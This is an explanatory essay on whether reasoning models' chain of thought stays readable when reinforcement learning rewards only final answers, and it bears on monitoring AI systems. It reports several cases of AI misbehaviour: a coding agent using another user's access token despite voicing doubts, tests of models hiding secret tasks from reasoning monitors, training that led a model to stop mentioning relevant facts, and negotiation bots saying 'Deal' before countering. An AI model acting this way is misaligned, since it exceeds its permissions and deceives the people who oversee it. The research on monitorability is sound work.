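# Whether language stays readable when reinforcement learning does not reward readability

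## What happens to readability when nothing rewards it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers teach it to reason largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Success often depends only on the final result, so the reward does not depend on whether people can read the working. Readability matters to AI companies because they now scan these texts, mostly with the help of other models, to catch their systems misbehaving.

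Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, includes both readable and unreadable reasoning. In one test, Mythos 5 was acting as a coding agent and came across another user's access token. It wrote in plain English that using the token would open a code change under that person's name, which was "ethically questionable", and a little later wrote, "Actually, wait. Should I be doing this?" before going ahead. The unreadable example comes from a card puzzle near the end of the model's training. The reasoning starts in ordinary language and gradually turns into long hyphenated strings of card symbols, arrows, capitals and skulls, including "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER" and the German word "verdammt". Anthropic calls this an extreme example, taken from the training environment where the problem was worst, and gives no cause. It saw illegible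 reasoning in only a few environments, during long attempts. The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or addressing a human, so it could evidently still write ordinary English.

### Where the reasoning goes unscored

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Pretraining doesn't reward clarity either, but by imitating this text the model learns to use words with their ordinary human meanings. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the result a "natural language prior", meaning that a model fresh from pretraining tends to use its chain of thought much as people use language.

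Reinforcement learning then changes the model by a policy gradient, a rule that makes outputs more likely when they score above a baseline and less likely when they score below it. Write x for the problem, z for the chain of thought and y for the final answer. The model produces z and then y, and a checker returns a score R(y), say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training compares this with a baseline b, for instance the model's average score on the same problem, and moves the model's weights in the direction

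(R(y) − b) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text and ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise it. The multiplier in front contains y and no z. The chain of thought therefore goes unscored, though it is far from untouched, since training pushes every word of it up or down by a number that comes from the answer alone. If two attempts at a problem both reach the right answer, one by way of textbook prose and the other by way of skulls and arrows, both get the same multiplier. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning text to activations, the numbers inside a neural network, which training also shapes only through what they contribute to the result.

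This kind of score is called an outcome reward. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR).

Developers could add a reward for clear reasoning, but they are reluctant to, partly because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to make it look good even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that direct supervision could make the text a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it avoids strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought to keep the reasoning informative and legible. This policy is sensible, but it also leaves out a reward for readability.

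The best-known statement of this worry came in July 2025 from Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They note that earlier chatbots went from pretraining to reinforcement learning from human feedback, so nearly all the pressure on their language came from data that people had written or judged. Training on outcomes, they argue, "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers greatly increase the computing power they spend on it. They cite research from 2020 and 2022 in which language models drifted away from legible English under outcome rewards, but those models were much smaller, and Korbak and colleagues did not measure drift in a reasoning model themselves. They also list other threats to models' written reasoning, including direct supervision of it and new architectures that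 reason in vectors instead of words. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* repeated the concern that even continued scaling of existing methods might do damage.

Korbak and colleagues point out that a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it must write something down. On hard enough problems, the chain of thought serves as its working memory, so information that matters has to pass through the text. This is only partly reassuring, because the design does not require the text to be understandable to people. Korbak and colleagues can imagine a model whose words have come to mean something else entirely, but they think the prior from pretraining keeps current models from working this way.

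### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a human, or a model standing in for one, can follow and understand a text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4. Gibberish scores 0, and so does reasoning in a different language from the user's question. A text that makes sense only in parts scores 2, and one that is easy to follow throughout scores 4. Confused or mistaken reasoning loses no points if a person can follow it. A language model does the grading. The team tested it on chains of thought they had deliberately made hard to read, for example by encoding them or rewriting them in an invented language, and the scores fell from nearly full marks to between zero and half marks.

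*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) considers a different reader, examining how reasoning traces interact with weaker models. The choice of reader matters because Emmons and colleagues give a zero to flawless Chinese reasoning about an English question, while a weaker model that knows both languages might use it without trouble.

Readability is different from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A readable derivation can be unfaithful if the model took its answer from a hint in the question and never mentions the hint. A model may also reason faithfully in a notation that people cannot read. Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot yet read a network's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it.

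Partly for that reason, researchers have shifted their attention to monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish faithfulness, as long as a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for.

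Readable reasoning helps a monitor, but reasoning can become harder to read without becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic found the reasoning of Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its predecessors. Yet on tests such as SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to carry out a hidden task under observation, Mythos 5 was generally worse than the earlier Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Drift in the language of the reasoning would be only one way for that to happen.

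### Three kinds of language drift

Language drift is the movement of a trained model's language away from the human language it started with. Formally, it can be treated as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The term is older than reasoning models. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) gives the most useful classification of drift. In its experiments, two programs played a guessing game with pairs of cartoon scenes. A speaker, which knew which scene was the target, described it, and a listener had to pick the target from the description. Most of the speakers had first learned English from human captions. Both programs earned a reward when the listener picked correctly, regardless of how good the speaker's English was.

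Structural drift damages grammar and fluency. One speaker model, later trained without any safeguard for its language, described a scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping".

Semantic drift changes what words mean but keeps the sentence grammatical. A speaker in the same study used "tree" to mean the ground. Something similar happens in reasoning models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that the model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever was overseeing or grading it.

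Pragmatic drift is stranger because it leaves both the grammar and the words intact. One speaker produced the sentence "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener that had trained alongside the speaker chose correctly. The two programs had settled on some further convention, which the researchers could not identify. The phrase might have come to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the pixels in the target were darker. Such a text reads well but does not meet the definition of legibility, because the reader does not recover what it conveys.

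A chain of thought resembles this game, except that the same model is both writer and reader. The model writes out its reasoning and then uses it to produce an answer, so the reward depends on whether the model itself can understand what it wrote. Each update changes the model in both roles at once, and the conventions it develops don't have to make sense to anyone else.

### From permitting opacity to favouring it

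Two claims about outcome reward are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that outcome reward permits opaque language without favouring it. The policy-gradient formula directly supports this claim, and Korbak and colleagues say only that an incentive for legibility may disappear. The strong claim is that outcome reward favours opaque language because such language earns more reward. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter post, includes a remark to this effect by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that good reinforcement learning shows itself when models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought". The remark has no measurement behind it, but the idea is reasonable. English evolved for talk between people, and a private shorthand might pack more reasoning into the same number of words. A penalty on length would strengthen the incentive to use such a shorthand, although the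 reward would then no longer depend on the outcome alone.

In principle, an experiment could separate the claims by translating an opaque chain of thought into clear English, keeping the content, and letting the model continue from the translation. This should reduce accuracy or increase length if the strong claim is right, and do neither if only the weak claim is right. Which claim is right also affects the remedy. If opacity brings no advantage, a slight reward for clear writing should be enough to prevent it without hurting performance. But if opacity improves performance, developers have to sacrifice some performance for every gain in clarity, and a company racing its competitors has reason to sacrifice little.

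Someone can accept only the weak claim and still be pessimistic. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes this view of o3, an OpenAI model that became known for its odd reasoning. The commenter doubts that o3's phrases were efficient, and suggests that its writing slowly changed "because nothing incentivized it to stick to a humanlike writing style". The general form of this view is a bridging claim that drift alone makes a model's language as hard to read as a preference for opacity would, so the weak and strong claims have the same practical consequences. The bridging claim requires four conditions.

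1. Language drifts even when no pressure pushes it.
2. The drift is fast enough to matter within a real training run.
3. No anchor, meaning nothing that pulls the language back towards human usage, is present by default.
4. The reader loses as much through drift as through selection for opacity.

A model's language can plausibly drift even when training neither rewards nor penalizes readability. Biologists speak of neutral drift when a trait changes by chance because its variants do equally well. Similarly, if an odd phrase happens to appear in several successful attempts, training makes it more common, even though it contributed nothing to their success. Chance could also make the phrase rare again, but there are vastly more unreadable ways to write than readable ones, so enough random changes would probably make the language unreadable. However, a policy gradient can reinforce only what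 the model actually produces, and a phrase that pretraining has made almost impossible may never appear in a successful attempt.

The speed of drift is harder to work out by reasoning alone. Language Hat's *On Thinkish* excerpts an essay which observes that Old English became unrecognisable even though its speakers always needed to understand one another. That took a thousand years, but the essay adds that gradient descent "can be very, very fast". The comparison shows that languages drift, but it gives no rate for a neural network. Whether drift matters depends on the number and size of the updates and the randomness in each, relative to the length of the run. Drift that would need ten times the longest run anybody can afford is harmless. However, drift may continue from one model to the next because, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion points out, a new model that learns from its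 predecessor's reasoning will probably inherit its oddities.

The absence of anchors is the most doubtful of the four conditions. An OpenAI paper on *CoT Monitoring* gives a reason why reasoning might stay in plain language without a reward for readability. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a program honestly or cheat on its tests. If it first writes that the task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, it becomes more likely to cheat, because such actions tend to follow such words in human text. Readable reasoning thus steers the model through associations it learned in pretraining. Language that drifted too far from ordinary use would no longer guide the model to its answer, so the outcome reward would indirectly penalize the drift. This looks like a real anchor early in training. It may weaken later, since the updates that change the model's words can also change how it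 responds to them, just as the listener in the guessing game learned what "Mike has a hat" was for.

Ordinary training may unintentionally keep reasoning readable in other ways. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final reply, so rewarding replies that people like could also affect the reasoning. Human raters who see the chain of thought may also let it influence how they judge the answer. A commercial model that still reasons in readable English is therefore weak evidence that reasoning would stay readable if training rewarded only outcomes.

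Opaque language that raises reward and language that merely drifts may not be equally bad for the reader. The first kind serves a function, and a working code tends to have regularities that a patient analyst or another model could exploit. Drifted language may have no system to find. It may also be much less serious, because if the drift consists of meaningless filler between clear sentences, the reader can skip the filler and lose nothing. Familiar words in new senses are worse. A reader who meets skulls and hyphens at least knows that they can no longer follow the text, but when a monitor takes "tree" to mean a tree, nothing prompts a second check, and a grader scoring the passage for legibility would probably give it the top score.

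## A worked example with two words that earn the same reward

An example simple enough to solve on paper shows how far language can drift when nothing pushes it. Suppose that at one recurring point in its reasoning, a language model chooses between a conventional word, "therefore", and an odd one, "marrow", which it uses in the same sense. The probability p of "therefore" is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where the logit t is a single number that sets the model's preference. The words are equally likely when t is 0, "therefore" has a probability of 0.9 when t is about 2.2, and "marrow" is more likely when t is negative.

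In each update the model writes one of the two words, finishes the problem and earns a reward R. The policy gradient then changes t by

η × (R − b) × (c − p)

where η is the step size, b is the baseline, and c is 1 if the model wrote "therefore" and 0 if it wrote "marrow". When p is 0.9, the last factor is 0.1 after "therefore" and −0.9 after "marrow". The rare word moves t nine times as far, but it turns up only a ninth as often.

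### A random walk

If the choice of word has no effect on the reward, the size of the push and the rarity of the word cancel. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen in an update,

E[change in t] = η × E[R − b] × E[c − p] = 0

because c averages exactly p. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the word. It is the weak claim in miniature: the reward permits "marrow" and does nothing to favour it.

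A single run still moves, because good and bad luck rarely balance exactly. The variance of one change is

η² × E[(R − b)²] × p(1 − p)

If the step size is 0.1 and the model solves half its problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 and a baseline of 0.5, then (R − b)² is always 0.25. When p is 0.9, the variance per update is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.000225, so the standard deviation is 0.015. Random steps partly cancel out, so 10,000 updates typically move t only about 100 times as far as one does. If the variance stays constant (a simplification, since it changes with p), t ends up with a standard deviation of 1.5. Since t starts at 2.2, it typically finishes between 0.7 and 3.7, which puts p between about 0.67 and 0.98.

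In some runs "marrow" nearly disappears, and in others it accounts for a third of the uses. Averaged over many runs, the share of "therefore" falls only from 90 per cent to about 83 over 10,000 updates. It falls even though the average of t stays the same, because p has much more room below 0.9 than above it, so a decrease in t lowers p by more than an equal increase raises it.

When pretraining favours one word more strongly, the probabilities hardly change. If "marrow" has a probability of 0.1 per cent after pretraining, the same 10,000 updates typically leave it between 0.09 and 0.12 per cent. The variance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when one word dominates, because training can rarely reinforce a word that almost never appears.

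The step size of 0.1 is a convenient number. A step size of 0.01 would cut the typical movement to a tenth, and the model would need a hundred times as many updates to move as far. Averaging each update over 100 independent attempts, which is closer to real practice, would also cut the movement to a tenth. The example therefore shows how the speed of movement depends on the settings, but not how fast a real model would move. A KL penalty would slow the movement further by pulling t back towards its starting value.

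### How wandering becomes decay

Chance alone moves this model's language about as readily towards convention as away from it. For readability to decay, something has to be lopsided.

One possible cause of unreadability is the number of odd words. If chance completely erased the starting preference between two equally rewarded words, each would be equally likely to become dominant. If "therefore" competed with 99 equally rewarded odd words instead of one, its chance would be one in a hundred. But language would become unreadable slowly this way, because the probabilities nearly stop changing whenever one word becomes dominant, and the starting preference can last for an extremely long time.

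A small drop in p can make whole sentences much harder to read. Suppose a sentence contains ten independent choices like this one, and the reader has to understand all ten. With p at 0.9 for each, about 35 per cent of sentences use the conventional word every time. After 10,000 updates, with the average at 0.83, about 16 per cent do. Real readers understand more sentences than these figures suggest, because they can often guess one strange word from the rest of the sentence, but guessing gets harder as the strange words accumulate.

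### Neutral genes and blind fish

Population genetics uses similar arithmetic. In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed what became the neutral theory of molecular evolution, according to which most genetic variation makes no difference to survival and spreads or vanishes by chance. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, much as each training update rests on a random sample of the model's words. In the simplest version of the theory, a neutral variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its present share, so a variant with a 90 per cent share has a 90 per cent chance of taking over. Continued change needs new mutations, which a policy gradient lacks because it only reweights what the model already writes.

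Cavefish are the obvious parallel to a language that loses its readability once nobody rewards it. Darwin attributed the blindness of cave animals to disuse. The modern version of this explanation is that mutations that damage the eye accumulate because selection doesn't remove them in the dark, and a random change to something as complex as an eye is much more likely to harm it than improve it. However, *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* points out that mutation alone would take a long time to make a whole population blind. Many of these populations also receive immigrants, which should keep reintroducing sight. Some biologists have proposed that chance speeds up the process, while others think that blindness is an advantage.

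There is substantial evidence for selection. Eyesight uses a lot of energy, so a fish that saves that energy may do better in the dark. *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* found signs of selection in genes associated with the lost traits in cavefish, but not in surface fish. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* links the loss of eyes to selection for another sense. But Rétaux and Casane (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* and concluded that chance and selection had acted together.

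The dispute is a reason for caution about language models, because a blind fish looks much the same whether its species lost its eyes through chance or selection. Similarly, an unreadable chain of thought doesn't show whether the reward favoured unreadability or merely permitted it.

Biologists test for selection by looking for a consistent direction of change. According to *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, Protas and colleagues found in 2007 that the genetic differences affecting cavefish eyes all pointed towards reduction, which they took as evidence of selection, while those affecting pigment showed a different pattern. The equivalent test for language is to train several copies of a model on the same problems and compare the odd habits they pick up. All the copies might move away from ordinary English because there are so many ways to do so, but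 chance would be a poor explanation if they all converged on the same strange shorthand. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that separate runs developed different habits, which fits drift better than selection.

### Words that accompany right answers

Training reinforces every word of a successful attempt, whether or not the word helped. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, argues that much of what reasoning models write is therefore left over from training, like an organ an animal no longer uses. The post recommends asking why a piece of reasoning coincided with high reward during training, instead of assuming that it helps the model reach its answer.

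The two-word model puts a limit on this idea. If "marrow" makes no difference, wrong answers lower its probability as much as right answers raise it, so on average its probability doesn't change. The same is true if the model tends to write "marrow" when a solution is already going well, because the model gives the word a higher probability at those points, and the update for each word is relative to that probability.

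A lasting push requires the word itself to change the result. If "therefore" leads to a right answer with probability r₁ and "marrow" with probability r₂, the average change in t is

η × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂)

Steady pushes add up while random ones mostly cancel, so even a small difference matters over a long run. With the numbers used above, a gap of 1.7 percentage points moves t by about 1.5 over 10,000 updates, which is as far as chance typically moves it. Genetics has a similar threshold. In the nearly neutral theory that Tomoko Ohta proposed in 1973, selection reliably removes a slightly harmful variant only if the harm is large enough for the population's size. Below that level, the outcome depends mostly on chance. Reward alone would be enough to establish an odd shorthand that raised a model's success rate by three or four points.

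So vestigial passages are most likely ones that once helped the model earn reward but no longer do. The post's main example is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications, rewarding it for following a simple hidden rule such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, a remark about the applicant's nationality might steer the model to the rewarded decision, and training would reinforce the remark. Later the model might learn to apply the rule without writing anything down. The remark would then have no effect on the reward, so training would neither remove it nor keep it accurate or clear.

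Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model to give its decision immediately. With its reasoning, the model followed the hidden rule 99.5 per cent of the time. Without it, the figure was 73.6 per cent under the original instructions and 81.3 per cent under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That is possible, but guessing would score 50 per cent, so even with the recommendation-only instructions the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The written reasoning may still have helped the model follow the rule.

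The same experiments show how such text can become misleading. Under a rule that approved only applicants with negative net income, a model that discussed income would usually have argued for a decision that seemed sensible but was wrong. Reasoning that ignored income, or focused on the applicant's master's degree, did better. Although nobody had rewarded concealment, training tended to make the model mention the relevant fact less often where mentioning it had initially been associated with wrong answers, and more often where it had been associated with right ones.

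A commenter on the post objects that a penalty on length would clear away useless words. The post accepts this but still advises against the penalty because it would also encourage a private shorthand. There is also evidence that models still use some of their strange text, whatever first produced it. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 experiment by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of reasoning traces considerably harmed performance.

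### Why real models may stay close to their starting language

In the two-word model, only chance moves t once the average push is zero. Theory and experiments on real networks suggest that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, even without a penalty for leaving it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that among the many ways to solve a new task, training on a model's own attempts leads to one close to where the model began.

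Shenfeld and colleagues start from a fact about filtering. If we sample many attempts from a model and throw away the failures, the remaining attempts form a new distribution. Of all the distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model. In the two-word case, if "therefore" appears in 90 per cent of all attempts and has no effect on success, it also appears in 90 per cent of the successful ones, so filtering removes the wrong answers without changing how often each word appears. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient converges on the nearest policy that always succeeds. One condition is that mixtures of the available policies are also available, which a neural network does not guarantee. The theorem also describes where training ends up in the ideal case, and we can learn little from it about the chance movements along the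 way.

One of their experiments closely resembles a choice between equivalent words. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones in handwritten images. For an image of any even digit, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all earned full reward. Reinforcement learning kept the network closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an arbitrary set of correct labels did, and the network forgot less of an unrelated skill. The results were similar for a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a reward for success alone. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's scores on older tests, while SFT raised its scores on the new tasks but lowered them on the old ones.

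This is limited evidence against rapid drift. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence and the loss of old skills, but a model can keep its general knowledge while its reasoning becomes harder to read. When they computed the set of correct labels nearest to the original digit network and used it for SFT, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning had not stayed as close to the original network as possible. The nearest solution may also be far from the original model if the task requires reasoning that the model almost never produces. The researchers say they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

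The ordinary meanings of words also limit drift, because they help to steer the model's reasoning. If writing "marrow" for "divide" caused two extra failures in every hundred problems, the push back towards "divide" would outweigh the typical effect of chance over 10,000 updates. Drift should therefore appear first in words that have little effect on the reasoning, such as connectives, interjections and remarks between steps. It could spread to more important words if the model learned their new meanings as they changed.

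Shared parameters make the outcome harder to predict. In the two-word model, t affects only one choice, whereas every weight in a language model affects many words in many contexts. An update that improves the model's algebra can also make "marrow" more likely, even though "marrow" did nothing to improve the algebra. This resembles what geneticists call hitchhiking, in which a neutral variant spreads because it is linked to a useful one. The side effect could equally favour plain English, and it can change the probabilities of thousands of word choices at once. It also acts roughly like mutation, because an update based on common words can raise the probability of an odd word that the model has never sampled.

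### Random rewards that push in one direction

The zero average depends on an idealised update rule. To test what happens under a real one, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards that carried no information about the text or the answer. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The share of solutions in which it wrote out Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, also rose from 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

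In the two-word model, going from 65 to 90 per cent would change t by about 1.6, slightly more than the typical movement in the worked example. The change took a few hundred training steps instead of 10,000, although each step drew on many sampled solutions. A model's style can therefore change quickly when the reward has nothing to do with style, but a pure random walk would not favour code over prose.

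Shao and colleagues trace the direction to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm GRPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of attempts. Clipping stops it from pushing a word's probability further once that probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, since the batch began. "Therefore" starts at 0.9, and a 20 per cent rise would take it to 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. "Marrow" starts at 0.1, so clipping stops the upward pushes once it passes 0.12. Random rewards push each word up some of the time, but clipping blocks more of these pushes for the rare word, so the common word gains.

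Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested almost exactly the two-word model, a choice between two options with equal average reward. The plain policy gradient favoured neither option, as the algebra predicts, while GRPO favoured the one that started out more likely. In their mathematics experiments with random rewards, methods that follow the true gradient left performance flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another.

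Researchers still dispute why the scores rose. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with such rewards activates shortcuts that rely on memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's words and that scores often rose without it, so they concluded that clipping did not cause the improvement. They do agree that clipping concentrates a model's output on what it already tends to write. In their experiments, outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it.

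They also calculated when random rewards without clipping should make a choice between two options more even, and found that this happens once one option has a probability above 0.824. Their update rule differs from the one used here, but the two-word model gives the same threshold. At 0.9, unclipped noise therefore tends to spread out the model's choices, while clipping works against this. The spreading fits the fall in the average from 0.9 to 0.83.

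This bias towards a model's existing habits mostly helps readability, at least at the start, because it protects the ordinary English the model learned in pretraining. But it would protect an odd habit just as well once that habit had become the common one. Some developers deliberately weaken the bias. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes Clip-Higher, a method that relaxes the upper limit so that the probability of unlikely words can increase more easily. It is meant to keep a model exploring new solutions, and it presumably makes it easier for new phrasings to become more likely as well.

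Other parts of real training may make drift last longer than the two-word model suggests. In that model, drift fades as the problems become easy. When the success rate and the baseline are both 99 per cent, the standard deviation of each update is a fifth of its earlier value. But GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores among attempts at the same problem, which enlarges small differences. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that AdamW, a widely used method for turning gradients into weight changes, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the reward. It also finds that momentum, the part of each weight change carried over from earlier ones, can push a model past the limit that clipping is meant to enforce.

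## Agents that learned to negotiate against copies of themselves

In the two-word example, the model that writes "marrow" is also its only reader. But researchers first saw language drift in pairs of programs that learned to talk to each other. Some of these programs started with no human language, so their codes show what reward produces without English as a starting point.

### Codes invented from nothing

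In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues had two small neural networks play a guessing game. One network, the answerer, saw an object with one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. The other, the questioner, could not see the object and had to name two of its properties, such as colour and shape. Over two rounds of question and answer, they exchanged single symbols that had no meaning at the start. Each network received a reward of 1 if the questioner got both properties right and −10 otherwise.

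The pairs always learned to win with the objects they trained on, but they rarely invented anything like a language. When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. The pair had no such code for objects outside its training set, so it succeeded on those only 25.6 per cent of the time. Kottur and colleagues then cut the questioner to three symbols, one for each kind of property, and the answerer to twelve, one for each possible value. The code was still hard to interpret, because the meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first. Symbols acquired stable meanings only when the answerer had four of them and kept no memory of earlier rounds. Success on new objects then rose to 74.4 per cent.

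All these codes earned nearly full reward on the training objects. The reward did not favor orderly codes, and there are far more disorderly ones.

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, got more orderly codes using training that did more to encourage order. Their agents moved around a flat simulated world and had to tell one another where to go or look. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, and combined them much as people combine words. Mordatch and Abbeel attribute this partly to a penalty on large vocabularies and partly to training on many different situations at once. They also rewarded messages that helped other agents predict the sender's goal, so the reward did not depend only on the outcome.

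When the world contained only one landmark, the agents formed no symbol for it, because the listener had only one place to go. A chain of thought could lose words for the same reason, since the model reading it may be able to work without words that a human reader might need.

### Books, hats and balls

In the best-known case of drift, the agents started with English. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents at Facebook to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each agent had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and the researchers chose the values so that the two agents could not both score 10. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

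The team paid people to play the same game online, collected 5,808 conversations, and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the team had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it only for its score in the final deal.

When both copies learned at once, their language diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues report this in a single sentence, with no transcript or measurement, so we don't know how far it diverged or how fast. To prevent it, they trained only one agent and kept its partner frozen as the original imitation model. They also gave the learning agent one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews later work by other researchers, who tested various schedules for alternating supervised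 training with self-play.

With these anchors, the agent kept most of its English. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts what people wrote, rose about 7 per cent, from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of the increase may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. The table shows average scores out of 10, with the agent's own score first and failed negotiations counted as zero. The version with planning simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message.

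| Training | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the imitation model but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The agents trained for reward tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitation model but made people walk away. The version with planning also often started messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it did this because these phrases usually came near the end of the human conversations, so a simulated partner was likely to accept whatever followed. The sentences were grammatical,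 but "deal" no longer meant that the agent accepted the offer. Training against a frozen partner ties an agent's language to how that partner interprets it, even when the interpretation is wrong.

The experiment became famous through inaccurate news reports. In June 2017 Facebook explained in a blog post that it had frozen the partner because the agents otherwise "developed their own language for negotiating". At the end of July, news outlets began reporting that the company had shut the bots down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, in which the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

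In fact, the researchers had simply changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. Even The Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting'* quotes Mike Lewis giving this reason. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) reports that the research continued. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the experiment, told Kahn that people keep seeing intentions in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations".

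Kahn also writes that the bots adopted their private language because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. That would support the strong claim, but there is little evidence for it. His example, "i i can i i i everything else", has eight words, and so does his translation, "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The private language may have been easier for the networks to handle in some other way, but Lewis and colleagues published no scores that would show an advantage for the pair whose language drifted.

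### Why a frozen partner holds language in place

An agent gains from using a word in a private way only if its partner understands that usage, and the partner can learn it only if it is still training rather than frozen. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) worked through the simplest case in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and presses a button. Both earn a reward if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square.

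Let u be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is correct in English, and v the probability that the executor presses the button named in the message. The pair succeeds when both follow English or both reverse it, so its chance of success is

uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

A pair that has swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue" therefore does as well as a pair that speaks English. Training moves u in proportion to v − ½ and v in proportion to u − ½, so each agent moves towards whatever its partner already does more than half the time.

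Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings end up swapped if u + v starts below 1. Suppose the executor understands English fairly well (v = 0.7), but the instructor usually picks the wrong message (u = 0.2). The executor adapts to the instructor's mistakes faster than the instructor corrects them. When v has fallen to 0.5, u has risen only to about 0.28, and both then fall to zero. If we instead freeze the executor at 0.7, u keeps rising and the instructor learns English.

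The average push is not zero, so usage does not change as a random walk would. If both agents start above ½, as they should after good training on human text, the reward also makes their English more conventional. The theorem explains how a weakly learned usage can reverse, but not why two fluent agents would abandon English. The Facebook negotiators' English was probably most vulnerable where it did not affect the reward, as with grammar, and in phrases they had barely learned.

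### Several tasks and several partners

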